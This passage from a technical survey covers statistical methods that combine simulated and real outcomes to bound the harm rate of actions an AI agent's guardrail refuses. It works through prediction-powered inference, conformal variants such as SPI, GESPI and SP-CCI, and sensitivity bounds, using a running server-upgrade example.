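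Their averages show that this matters. In the case with four starting positions, π0's mean simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. The mean real score was 0.825, and PPI pulls the estimate down to about 0.78. If the RoboCASA objects are harder to pick up, this drop is a bias. The rectifier can't remove it, because it compares reality with simulation only on the 120 paired objects. The server company can avoid the problem by drawing both the paired and the extra cases from its log of refused upgrades.

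Nobody knows the true average score on real robots, so the coverage of the real-robot intervals can't be checked directly. Badithela and colleagues instead tested coverage by using one simulator setting as "reality" and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. The correlation between the two was about 0.97, far higher than in any comparison with real robots. They also tested coverage on artificial random numbers. These tests support the statistical procedure but don't show how much harm the mismatch in objects does.

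The same test included a control-variate method another group had developed for combining driving simulations with real driving logs. Its coverage seemed to fall as the number of simulations grew. The method puts an estimated variance into a formula that is valid only if that value is at least the true variance, and with few pairs the estimate can be too small.

### Learned world models as the simulator

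Badithela and colleagues used a physics-based simulator, which takes considerable work to set up for each task. They suggest replacing it with video-generating world models and measuring how well these models' outcomes correlate with real ones in paired trials.

PPI depends on the correlation between real and simulated outcomes of individual trials under a single policy, but published results mostly give the correlation between real and simulated success rates across policies. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 real and 50 simulated trials for each of several robot policies and found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this measure, which is high when the policies that succeed most often in reality also succeed most often in the model.

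The correlation between simulated and real outcomes across policies can differ completely from the correlation within each policy. Suppose a world model has each policy's success rate exactly right but draws each trial's outcome at random at that rate. With enough trials, the correlation would be perfect across policies but zero within each policy, so the model would save no real trials.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* ran all its policies on the same 90 sessions, so data of this kind could also give the correlation within each policy. In that study, GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether each task had succeeded. PPI's rectifier corrects the combined error of the world model and the judge, provided that the real outcomes come from a more reliable source.

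The false successes described earlier also matter for PPI. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to the training data to reduce them. In *DreamTrue*, the baseline models' predictions followed the line 0.919 × (true success rate) + 0.087, where the "true" rate came from a physics simulator. On this line, a policy with a 10% success rate would appear to succeed 18% of the time, and one with a 90% success rate would appear to succeed 91% of the time. Because the error depends on the policy, a rectifier measured on one policy can't correct the estimate for another. The server company would therefore need new pairs after a major change to its agent.

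When harm is rare, even a clear improvement in a world model may reduce the number of real trials needed only slightly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a repair that raised recall from 53% to 70% at a 10% false-positive rate, on rollouts from the training mixture. Suppose a simulator predicted harm with the same recall and false-positive rate, before and after the repair, and 5% of actions were harmful. By Chen, Guo and Li's formula, the repair would increase the reduction in real labels from about 8% to 15%. Even after the repair, false alarms would outnumber correctly predicted harms by almost three to one.

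### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much any correction of this kind can reduce the number of true scores needed. They consider a model that passes or fails each test case, with a few true scores and many scores from a judge. No unbiased estimator can do better than PPI with the best weight, which makes n true scores worth at most n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model passes, then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at most halve the number of true scores needed.

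The result assumes that scores are yes-or-no and that the cases with true labels are a uniformly random sample. For judges that give graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for PPI, not for every unbiased estimator. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the evaluated model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε.

In the server example, a harmless upgrade counts as a pass and the simulator is the judge. The pass rate is 95%, so the simulator must be right on more than 95% of upgrades to save more than half the real trials. That standard is demanding, because labelling every upgrade harmless is already right 95% of the time and saves no trials. At a 1% harm rate, the simulator would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

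The simulator in the example is right on 384 of 400 pairs, or 96%, so it narrowly avoids the factor-of-two condition. It makes 16 errors and there are 20 harms, so ε is 0.8 and the limit on the factor is 2.5. The actual factor is only about 1.25, because 14 of the errors are missed harms. If the simulator had caught all 20 harms and made 16 false alarms instead, the pairs would have been worth about twice as many, with a weight of about 0.53. When harm is rare, an overcautious simulator is therefore more useful than an equally accurate one that misses harms.

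Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit for language models judging other language models. On *MMLU*, a multiple-choice exam, a judge giving yes-or-no scores reduced the number of true labels needed by more than a factor of two only when a leading model of the time judged a much weaker one. They note that larger reductions are possible when judging is much easier than the task. A simulator of harm doesn't obviously have that advantage, since it has to predict the same outcomes as the world model.

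### Random trials and rare harms

All these methods need the pairs to be a random sample of the cases in question. If engineers run only the upgrades they understand well, the simulator may make no mistakes on them. The rectifier would then be zero, and the estimate would stay at the simulated 2%. The company can correct for unequal but known chances of selection by weighting, as before, but PPI can't estimate the harm from actions that are never run.

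When harms are rare, the company also needs many trials to bound their rate. Suppose it runs n random actions and none causes harm. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. With 400 harmless trials, the bound is 0.75%. To show that the rate is below the guardrail's 1% threshold, the company needs about 300 trials with no harm.

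Simulation can't get round this bound. Every real harm is either one that the simulator also labels harmful or one that it misses, so

real harm rate ≤ simulated harm rate + rate of missed harms.

The company can estimate the simulated harm rate as precisely as it likes by running more simulations, but it needs real trials to put an upper bound on the rate of missed harms. If no missed harms appear in n pairs, that bound is again about 3/n.

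The usual PPI interval can omit this uncertainty. Suppose the simulator labels 10 of the 10,000 upgrades harmful, and the 400 pairs contain no harm, real or simulated. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then both zero, so PPI gives 0.1% ± 0.06%, the same interval as simulation alone. But if the true rate were 0.5%, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no real harm in 400 trials. With few or no observed harms, the company should use the 3/n bound or an interval valid for small samples, such as SureSim's.

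It takes about three million random trials, all harmless, to support a claim of one harm in a million actions. At a thousand trials a day, they would take more than eight years.

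## Building prediction sets from few real and many simulated labels

PPI estimates a rate, such as the share of refused upgrades that would cause harm. A prediction set instead needs a score threshold, which varies considerably from one small real sample to another. If the server company has 50 real outages and wants 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction sets the threshold at the 46th smallest score. Coverage then averages 46/51, or 90.2%, but it varies between samples of 50 with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With fewer than nine outages, the method gives no finite threshold. Simulated outages are easy to generate, so the company could add them to the real ones and calibrate on both.

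### What pooling does to coverage

Suppose, as before, that the world model's errors in predicting outage length have a standard deviation of 2 minutes in reality and 1 minute in the simulator. The company pools its 50 real outages with 950 simulated ones and runs the usual steps. The threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores, or about 1.72 minutes, and the resulting prediction sets cover only about 61% of real outages. Coverage was 59% with no real outages in the calibration set.

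About 100 scores lie above the threshold, as a 90% target requires. Roughly 80 are simulated (8.5% of the simulated scores) and 20 are real (39% of the real scores). The threshold is correct for a mixture of 95% simulated and 5% real outages, which the company will never face. Even a half-real pool would give only 81% coverage of real outages, while calibrating on the 50 real outages alone gives 90%.

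### SPI: keeping the threshold between two real scores

Bashari and colleagues propose synthetic-powered predictive inference (SPI), which uses simulated scores but limits how far they can move the threshold. SPI takes n real scores, N simulated scores and a setting β between 0 and 1.

1. Build the windows. With the new case there will be n + 1 real scores. If the simulator were perfect, one could calculate roughly where the r-th smallest of them would fall among the simulated scores. Each rank r gets a window of simulated scores that would contain it with probability at least 1 − β.
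2. Apply the score transporter. For each candidate outcome of the new case, compute the score and find its rank r among the real scores. Then replace it with the largest simulated score in the window for rank r that does not exceed it. If the score lies outside the window, use the nearer end.
3. Compute the ordinary conformal threshold from the simulated scores alone, and keep the candidate if its transported score is at or below that threshold.

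The positions of the windows depend only on n, N and β, so coverage can be bounded however bad the simulator is. With 15 real scores, 1,000 simulated ones, β = 0.4 and a 90% target, the windows for the 13 lowest ranks end at or below the simulated threshold, so SPI always keeps an outcome with one of those ranks. The window for the 16th rank starts above the threshold, so SPI always rejects an outcome with that rank. If the real cases are exchangeable with the new one, the true outcome's score is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks. Coverage is therefore between 13/16 and 15/16, or 81% and 94%.

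The bound holds even if engineers tune the simulator on the same real cases, although this tuning would bias a PPI rectifier. Simply mixing the real and simulated scores would invalidate the bound.

Together, the three steps keep the simulated threshold if it lies between two particular real scores and otherwise replace it with the nearer of the two. In the example with 15 real cases, these are the 13th and 15th smallest scores. For the company's 50 real and 950 simulated outages, they are the 44th and 48th. The simulated threshold of 1.645 minutes is far below both, so SPI uses the 44th real score, typically about 3 minutes. Coverage is 44/51, or 86%, which is much better than pooling but worse than using the real outages alone.

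Bashari and colleagues tested SPI on *ImageNet*, a collection of labelled photographs, using 30 kinds of object. For each kind, they had 15 real photographs and 1,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion, and they aimed for 95% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 19 real photographs per kind for that target, so with 15 it returned all 30 labels every time. Calibrating on generated images alone gave coverage between 0.6% and 99.3%. SPI's coverage was between 93.6% and 99.4%, and its sets typically contained three to seven labels.

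These sets are far more useful than a list of all 30 labels, but the generated images deserve only part of the credit. With a 95% target, SPI's guaranteed range is 15/16 to 1, and its rule is to use the simulated threshold or the largest real score, whichever is greater. Ordinary conformal prediction also uses the largest of 15 real scores when the target is 90%. Bashari and colleagues ran that version too:

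| Kind of object | Generated images only, 95% target | SPI, 95% target | Real photographs only, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 56.7% (2.3 labels) | 94.1% (4.2 labels) | 94.1% (4.0 labels) |
| Admiral butterfly | 0.6% (3.6 labels) | 93.6% (5.8 labels) | 93.6% (5.6 labels) |
| Lighter | 95.2% (3.9 labels) | 96.8% (5.8 labels) | 94.2% (5.4 labels) |

Most of the reduction in set size, from 30 labels to about five, therefore comes from lowering the minimum coverage from 95% to 93.75%. The generated images can then only enlarge the sets. They do this usefully for lighters, where the images are realistic, but hardly at all for huskies.

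With a 90% coverage target, the generated images can also shrink the prediction sets, and poor images lowered coverage below the target. For huskies, coverage fell from 94.1% with real photographs alone to 80.4% with SPI, about the guaranteed minimum.

### GESPI: a ceiling on the miss rate

SPI's floor follows from the sample sizes and β. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, let the user set the ceiling on errors directly. Their method, GESPI, runs an existing procedure three times. For conformal prediction, the runs use the real cases at the permitted miss rate α, the real cases at a looser rate α + ε, and the pooled cases at α. The prediction set for a new case x is

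C(x) = C_real,α(x) ∩ [C_pool,α(x) ∪ C_real,α+ε(x)].

Allowing fewer misses gives a larger set, so C_real,α contains C_real,α+ε. The final set therefore contains C_real,α+ε and misses at most a fraction α + ε of outcomes on average, whatever the simulated data look like. In terms of thresholds, GESPI keeps the pooled threshold between the two thresholds from real data.

With α = 10% and ε = 5%, the limits for the 50 outages are the 44th and 46th smallest real scores. The pooled threshold of 1.72 minutes is below both, so GESPI uses the 44th and covers 86% of outages, the same as SPI. If the simulator's errors were twice as large as real ones, the pooled threshold would be above both limits, and GESPI would use the 46th score, as if there were no simulator.

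As Bashari and colleagues say, GESPI falls back on the real data when the simulated data are poor, but the protection this gives depends on the direction of the error. A simulator whose errors are too large leaves the original target intact, while one whose errors are too small, the more dangerous fault, loosens it by the full ε. They suggest setting ε to a fraction of α, such as 0.2α or 0.5α, and choosing a larger fraction only with more trust in the simulated data or more tolerance for risk.

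Good simulated data protect against an unlucky real sample. In a repeat of the ImageNet test with another image generator (α = 5%, ε = 2%), the looser real-data threshold alone gave coverage for magpies as low as 60% with some samples of 15 photographs, while GESPI stayed close to 95%. SPI performed similarly in that test, as expected, since both methods use the largest real score as their lower limit.

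The labels can come from a model's own predictions. Bashari and colleagues used GESPI to decide which parts of a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold2 to withhold as unreliable. For calibration they had 10 real proteins and 1,000 related sequences with no known structure, for which they approximated the errors using predicted structures. For one protein, the method that used only real data withheld the whole structure. GESPI withheld 85.6%, and about 7% of the structure was both accepted and wrong by more than 3 ångströms. This exceeded the 5% target but not the 10% ceiling, which applies to the average over proteins. The ceiling depends only on the real proteins, so errors in the circular labels do not invalidate it.

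GESPI also works for yes-or-no tests. Suppose the company wants to certify that a group of upgrades has a harm rate below 1%, with at most a 5% chance of certifying wrongly. Using real trials alone, it needs 299 random trials, all harmless. With ε = 2%, GESPI would certify after 265 harmless trials if the pooled real and simulated trials also passed at 5%. The chance of a wrong certificate could then be as high as 7%. But 265 harmless trials would support a 7% test without any simulation, so the company shouldn't credit the simulator with saving 34 trials.

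### SP-CCI: correcting the miss rate

SPI and GESPI limit the influence of simulated labels without correcting them. Synthetic data-powered conformal counterfactual inference (SP-CCI), a method from Farzaneh and colleagues, corrects them with a rectifier. Their example is an expensive medical treatment that few patients receive. The company would face the same shortage of real labels if it ran a few of its refused upgrades, chosen at random, and wanted intervals for the outages that the rest would have caused.

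One model supplies a lower and an upper estimate for each outcome, and calibration widens the interval between them by an amount η on both sides. A second model supplies a counterfactual label for each upgrade that did not run. It also labels the upgrades that did run, so those have both a real and a simulated outcome. The calibration works as follows:

1. For a trial value of η, find the share of simulated labels that fall outside their intervals among the upgrades that did not run.
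2. Among the upgrades that ran, find how much more often the real outcomes fall outside than the simulated ones. Add this difference, which is the rectifier, to the share from the first step.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, large enough that the total exceeds the true miss rate with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Choose the smallest η for which the total is at most α.

In the outage example, an interval of 1.645 minutes on either side of the prediction misses 10% of simulated outages and 41% of real ones, so the rectifier is 31 points and the corrected miss rate is 41%. An interval of 3.29 minutes on either side misses 0.1% of simulated outages and 10% of real ones, and the corrected miss rate is 10%, matching the real rate. A poor simulator makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

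SP-CCI uses propensity weights so that the real and simulated cases each represent all proposed upgrades, although Farzaneh and colleagues state the guarantee for untreated cases. To get coverage only for the upgrades that did not run, a company would leave the simulated cases unweighted and give the real ones weights proportional to (1 − e(x))/e(x), as before.

### The IHDP test and its guarantees

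Farzaneh and colleagues tested SP-CCI on data derived from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), which offered an early-childhood programme to premature infants. The training set had 747 children, about a fifth of whom took part. The task was to build prediction sets that contain, at least 85% of the time, the cognitive score a child outside the programme would have had in it. They used 50 runs and four sources of simulated labels, including a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on the data.

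| Method | Average interval width | Runs with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes only (Lei and Candès) | 20.24 | 3% |
| GESPI as tested, ceiling α + ε = 15% | 5.56 | 4% |
| GESPI as tested, α = 15% and ε = 5% | 3.49 | 42% |
| SP-CCI, four sources of labels | 3.5–4.3 | 2–6% |

The last column measures each method against the kind of guarantee SP-CCI gives. SP-CCI guarantees that at least 1 − δ of calibration sets, here 90%, will give coverage of 85% or more. Lei and Candès's method guarantees 85% coverage only on average over calibration sets. GESPI with α = 15% and ε = 5% guarantees an average of 80%, so its coverage could fall below 85% in 42% of runs without violating that guarantee.

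This difference does not depend on simulated labels. If the company calibrates on 50 real outages with a 90% target, coverage will average 90.2% but will be below 90% for 43% of possible samples. The company can get the stronger kind of guarantee from the same outages by using the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th. Coverage is then at least 90% for about 97% of samples, and the typical threshold rises from 3.3 to 4.1 minutes.

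The figures for GESPI are doubtful for another reason. With a 15% ceiling, GESPI's interval must contain the real-data interval for α = 15%, which had an average width of 20.24 here, so GESPI's average width can't be 5.56. Farzaneh and colleagues say they intersected all three intervals, but GESPI's formula intersects one with the union of the other two. Intersecting all three gives narrower intervals but no longer guarantees the ceiling, so the 42% is probably not evidence about GESPI.

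SP-CCI's widths also need checking before anyone relies on them. An appendix gives an average of 14.31 for what appears to be the same setting as the 3.52 in the main results. SP-CCI would still beat the real-data method, but by 30% rather than 83%. The margin in the third step is a further problem. The published formula is

margin = C · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), with C = 2/min e(x) + 1/(1 − max e(x)),

where n is the number of treated cases. C is at least 5.8 for any propensities, so with δ = 0.1 the margin alone exceeds the permitted 15% unless there are more than 1,700 treated cases. The training set has about 150. A later formula in the same paper omits C, which would reduce the margin to about 9 points. If the experiments used that formula, the proof does not cover the reported intervals.

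Even the "real" labels in this test were generated by a formula. The children's 25 recorded characteristics, such as birth weight, are real, but no child can both join the programme and stay out of it, so the benchmark's creator used the formula to generate each child's cognitive score with and without the programme. The measured coverage therefore applies only to the formula's output. This is a reasonable way to test a statistical procedure, especially since the simulated labels came from other models, but it can't show how well those models predict outcomes for real children.

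### Making coverage more even across cases

In the earlier example with restarts and upgrades, the weighted threshold covered 90% of all proposals but only 80% of upgrades. In *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, Chen and Li (2026) use simulated labels to reduce such differences in coverage, which they call improving conditional coverage.

Their method first learns a threshold q(x) that is higher for cases where the model tends to make larger errors. It does this by minimising a "pinball" loss. For a 90% target, a threshold that is one minute too low costs 0.9 and one that is one minute too high costs 0.1. The expected loss is lowest where 90% of scores fall below the threshold. The few real cases give a noisy estimate of this loss, so Chen and Li improve it in the same way that PPI improves a harm rate:

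loss = (loss on real labels) + λ · [loss on many simulated labels − loss on simulated labels for the real cases].

A second step uses real cases that were not used in the first. It computes the score minus q(x) for each case, takes the usual k-th smallest of these differences, and adds that value to every threshold. The rank argument applies to these held-out cases, so average coverage reaches the target even if the learned thresholds are useless.

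If the simulator makes every threshold two minutes too low, the correction adds the two minutes back. If only the upgrade thresholds are too low, the correction still raises all of them. Average coverage is then right, but the sets cover restarts too often and upgrades too rarely.

Chen and Li tested this on eight regression datasets, including bike rentals, diamond prices and gas-turbine emissions. They ran two existing conformal methods with and without simulated labels, with a target of 90% coverage. They sorted the test cases into 30 groups and measured how far each group's coverage was from the target. For both methods, simulated labels reduced this error on every dataset except a wave-energy one with 49 outcomes per case.

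For diamond prices, one of the methods reduced the typical gap (root mean square over groups) from 8.4 to 5.8 percentage points. Coverage in the worst slice of the data rose from 72% to 82%. Average coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for every method on every dataset, and the simulated labels also made the prediction sets smaller on average.

SPI did worse than ordinary conformal prediction on the same measure for all eight datasets. It adjusts a single threshold that applies to every case, so it can't set a looser one for difficult cases. Its average coverage was also slightly low, at 88.2–89.6%.

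The simulated labels in these tests were unusually good because they came from a model that Chen and Li had trained on 16% of each dataset's real outcomes, while only 3% went to training and calibrating the predictor. A company that has inherited a good model without its training data is in a similar position, but one whose simulator has never been checked against refused actions should expect worse results.

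The improvement also shrank as the number of real labels increased. For diamond prices, it fell by more than 80% when the number of real labels quadrupled. Adding simulated labels beyond a modest number made little difference. Labelling 5% of the diamond dataset gave about 90% of the improvement from labelling 40%.

In another test, two language models rated chatbot answers that people had also rated. The cheaper model's labels reduced the grouped error by 25% and the more expensive one's by 40%. Yet both models' ratings were further from the human ratings, on average, than a constant guess of the median. The labels helped because they gave some indication of which answers the predictor would misjudge badly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator's labels will be useful for this purpose.

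Chen and Li's main practical advice is to reserve some real cases for the final calibration and not use them to train a model, choose λ or decide when to stop training. In their tests, this took half of the real cases available for calibration, which is a lot when labels are scarce. But it ensures that mistakes in the simulator can't lower the guaranteed average coverage.

### Choosing a method

For refused actions, all these methods still depend on randomly chosen trials. The methods differ in how many trials they need and in what happens when the simulator is wrong.

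| Method | Real cases | Guarantee | If simulated errors are too small | If simulated errors are too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases only | At least 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% | Average coverage of 1 − α | No effect | No effect |
| SPI | 15 per class in the ImageNet test | Average coverage above a floor set by n, N, α and β | Coverage falls to the floor | Sets grow, up to a limit that may be infinite |
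| GESPI | Enough for a finite threshold at α + ε | Average miss rate of at most α + ε | Miss rate rises towards α + ε | Sets grow, at most to the real-data size |
| SP-CCI | Over 1,700 by the published margin, for 85% coverage and δ = 0.1 | Coverage of 1 − α for at least 1 − δ of calibration sets | Rectifier widens the intervals | Rectifier narrows the intervals |
| Learned thresholds with an untouched split | About 120 to 690 in Chen and Li's tests | Average coverage of 1 − α | Average holds, but coverage may be uneven | Average holds, but coverage may be uneven |

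With fewer than 19 real harms, the simplest option is to use the largest real score and claim coverage of n/(n + 1), which is 93.75% for 15 harms. SPI or GESPI is worth adding if the company has reason to trust the simulator, because either can widen sets that an unlucky sample made too narrow. The company should then quote the floor or the ceiling as the guarantee, not the target.

With a few dozen real cases, the default should be to use real data alone. A safety claim usually concerns one guardrail, calibrated once, so a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets is more relevant than one that holds on average over all of them. For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, the company needs at least 22 real cases, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. SP-CCI aims at this kind of guarantee, but the company should recompute the margin for its own propensities and number of trials before using it.

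If the company has a hundred or more real cases, it can split them and hold some out. It can then use simulated labels to learn where the world model is least accurate, and set the final threshold with the held-out real cases.

The company should fix the method, β or ε, and the simulator version before looking at the resulting sets. Someone who tries several combinations and keeps the one with the narrowest sets will tend to select a threshold that is too low by chance, and the guarantee for a single method doesn't account for that selection. To compare several combinations, the company can use one part of the real data to choose among them and calibrate the chosen one on the unused part.

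## What can be claimed when no real outcome exists

The corrections so far all need real outcomes for the actions in question. The company will never have real outcomes for deleting a production database, and it has none for commands that nobody has run. It can still make claims about such actions, but each claim needs an assumption to replace the missing outcomes.

### Bounds without assumptions

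Suppose the guardrail allowed 20% of the actions the agent proposed last year, and 1% of those caused harm. The company wants to know what the harm rate would have been if every proposed action had run:

overall rate = 0.2 × (rate for allowed actions) + 0.8 × (rate for refused actions).

The first term is 0.2%. The second term is anywhere from 0 to 80%, because the refused actions might all have been harmless or all harmful. The overall rate is therefore between 0.2% and 80.2%.

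The econometrics blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) splits the average outcome of a treatment in the same way and credits Manski (1990) with deriving such bounds. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2015), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, review the usual next step, sensitivity analysis, in which researchers add an assumption they can't test with the data and vary it to see how much the answer changes.

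The range is 80 percentage points wide because the guardrail refused 80% of the actions. Collecting a longer log under the same guardrail won't narrow it. *Hidden Tails* gives an example in which only a quarter of cases have recorded outcomes, and half of those outcomes are 0 and half are 1. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong in half the recorded cases. If all the missing outcomes are 0, the first model is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the second in 87.5%. If they are all 1, the figures swap, so even an infinite record couldn't show which model is better.

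Trying some of the refused actions narrows the range. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) applies worst-case values only to the cases with little or no overlap. Suppose the company can run random trials on most of the refused actions, a group that makes up 70% of all proposals, and finds a 4% harm rate. The other refused actions, 10% of all proposals, are too dangerous to try. Ignoring sampling error, the overall rate is then at least 0.2% + 2.8% = 3% and at most 13%.

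The choice of trials also affects how much ambiguity they remove. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, *Hidden Tails* recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Choosing the most informative outcomes to recover removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about the worst losses, compared with 16% for choosing at random. The estimates of ambiguity relied on an assumed limit on how far hidden outcomes could differ from observed ones.

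### Assuming a limit on the simulator's error

The company's simulator gives a 2% harm rate for the refused actions. If that figure is wrong by at most a factor of five, the true rate for refused actions is between 0.4% and 10%, and the overall rate is between about 0.5% and 8.2%. Other factors give other ranges:

| Assumed limit on the simulator's error | Harm rate, refused actions | Harm rate, all proposals |
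|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0.2–80.2% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.2–20% | 0.4–16.2% |
| Factor of 5 | 0.4–10% | 0.5–8.2% |
| Factor of 2 | 1–4% | 1.0–3.4% |

The simulator and the log are the same in every row, so the difference between 80.2% and 8.2% comes entirely from the factor of five. Running more simulations would only make the 2% more precise.

It is often more useful to work out how far the simulator would have to understate harm to change the decision. If the company can accept an overall harm rate of 5%, the refused actions can contribute up to 4.8 points, or a 6% harm rate among those actions. The decision stands as long as the simulator understates harm by no more than a factor of three. People can then argue about whether a larger error is plausible.

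The method of Jin and colleagues, described earlier, does this for individual predictions. Its limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which a hidden characteristic could multiply or divide a person's odds of receiving a treatment. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindsets, the evidence for a benefit held at a Γ of 2 for 7.2% of students. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) presents an equivalent algorithm, developed independently.

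Most published methods of this kind compare hidden outcomes with observed ones. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) limits the ratio between the two risks. *Hidden Tails* limits the ratio between their odds, so the resulting probability never exceeds 100%. Both methods compare cases with the same recorded features, so some of those cases must have observed outcomes. When a guardrail uses a fixed threshold, no case with the same features as a refused action has an observed outcome. The company therefore has to compare reality with the simulator, and its factor of five is a claim about the simulator's accuracy.

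### What could support a factor of five

The best support for a factor of five would be a comparison of simulated and real harm rates for similar actions. In the earlier trial of 400 refused upgrades, the real rate was 5% and the simulated rate was 2%, a ratio of 2.5. The exact interval for the real rate, 3.1% to 7.6%, puts the ratio between roughly 1.5 and 3.8, which supports a factor of five for those upgrades. Using the same factor for database deletions assumes that the simulator is not much worse at deletions.

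The company can partly test that assumption on the kinds of action it has tried. Suppose it has real harm rates for 12 kinds, and the simulator was within a factor of five for all of them. If a new kind were exchangeable with those 12, the rank argument from conformal prediction would give at most a 1 in 13 chance, about 8%, that the simulator's error on it is larger than on any of the 12. But the company tried those 12 kinds because they seemed safe enough, and deletions did not, so the 8% is probably too low.

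Engineers can also read the simulator's code and list the ways a deletion could cause harm that the simulator leaves out. This matters most when the simulated harm rate is zero, because five times zero is zero and the assumption would imply that the action is perfectly safe. For such actions, the company needs a limit in percentage points instead of a ratio.

Subject knowledge can sometimes show how strong an unobserved confounder could plausibly be. Jin and colleagues recount how Cornfield and colleagues (1959) answered the suggestion that a hormone caused both smoking and lung cancer. They calculated how strongly the hormone would have to be associated with smoking to explain the link, and concluded that no such factor could reasonably exist. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) likewise recommends reporting bounds whose limits come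 from knowledge of the field or from the study's design. If someone chooses a factor of five because it gives an acceptable upper bound, neither of these supports the choice.

### Prediction sets that allow for an assumed gap

By the total variation bound derived earlier, real coverage is at least the simulated coverage minus the distance d between the simulated and real score distributions. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the prediction sets to allow for this loss. The developer assumes that d is at most ρ, raises the simulated coverage target from 1 − α to 1 − α + ρ, and uses the resulting score threshold.

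Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed the approach for a family of distances called f-divergences. They proved that the worst-case threshold is always an ordinary threshold at a higher coverage level, and that this level doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores. Their proofs leave out total variation, but Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, cover it. They let every score move by up to ε and let a fraction ρ of the scores move any distance at all. The worst-case threshold is then

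Q(1 − α + ρ) + ε,

where Q(β) is the value that a fraction β of simulated scores fall at or below. Setting ε to zero gives the total variation case.

If ρ is at least α, allowing for ρ leaves no permitted misses, so the guaranteed set contains every possible outcome. This happens in the outage example, where the standard deviation is 1 minute for simulated errors and 2 minutes for real errors. The total variation distance between the two error distributions is 32 percentage points, more than the 10 points that a 90% target permits.

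Allowing small movements helps a lot here. Real errors are twice the simulated ones, so matching the two by rank moves only 4.6% of the scores by more than 2 minutes. With ε = 2 and ρ = 0.046, the threshold is about 3.9 minutes, which covers 95% of real outages. This is slightly more than necessary, since the correct threshold is 3.3 minutes. But choosing ε and ρ requires knowing roughly how much larger the real errors are.

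Safety claims about rare harms need very small distances. If the sets cover 99.99% of simulated outcomes and the company wants to claim 99.9% coverage in reality, then

0.9999 − d ≥ 0.999, so d ≤ 0.0009.

To guarantee 99.9% coverage of real outcomes with sets that reach 99.99% in simulation, the probability of any event may differ by at most 0.09 percentage points between the simulated and real scores. Even sets that never missed in simulation would allow a difference of only 0.1 points. Reaching 99.99% coverage in simulation is easy because it takes only about 10,000 simulated cases.

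Few simulators are likely to be that close to reality. Cauchois and colleagues report that when other researchers built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, following the original procedures, accuracy fell from the published figures by 3 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and by more than 11 on the other. A model's accuracy is the probability of an event, so the total variation distance between the old and new versions of the second benchmark is at least 11 points. Both versions contained real photographs, yet this distance is more than a hundred times the permitted 0.09 points.

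Confirming such a small distance would also make the simulator unnecessary. At a minimum, the company would have to show that real outcomes fall outside the sets no more than 0.1% of the time. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3,000 real outcomes without a miss, and those alone would support a claim of 99.9% coverage.

For rare events, a bound on the ratio between real and simulated probabilities is less demanding than a bound on total variation. Jin and colleagues build prediction sets by bounding this ratio for every combination of case and outcome. If no combination is more than five times as likely in reality as in simulation, the real miss rate is at most five times the simulated one, so 99.99% coverage in simulation guarantees at least 99.95% in reality. However, no finite bound on the ratio holds if reality contains even one kind of harm that the simulator never produces, whereas a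 bound on total variation can still hold if such harms are rare enough.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies robust conformal prediction to synthetic data for a car avoiding two moving obstacles. A generative model infers current conditions from how fast the obstacles move sideways and produces prediction errors suited to those conditions. When the car planned its whole route in advance, calibrating on generated errors alone led to safety violations. With an added margin for the generator's error, coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten test environments.

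Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. To set the margin, they estimate the shift from a few outcomes in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions already seen. In their tests, "reality" was itself a simulator, and most of the unseen environments lay between ones the generator had trained on. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible shift from variation within the existing data and call their method heuristic. For an action nobody has taken, both approaches assume that the unknown gap resembles a known one.

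### Agreement among simulators or AI judges

A company without real outcomes might ask several simulators, or several language models, whether an action is harmful and treat their agreement as confirmation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much evidence such agreement provides. Five small open-weight models, each prompted in two styles, served as ten judges. They picked the better of two answers in 1,133 comparisons with trusted labels.

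The average correlation ρ̄ between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ̄, so any number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

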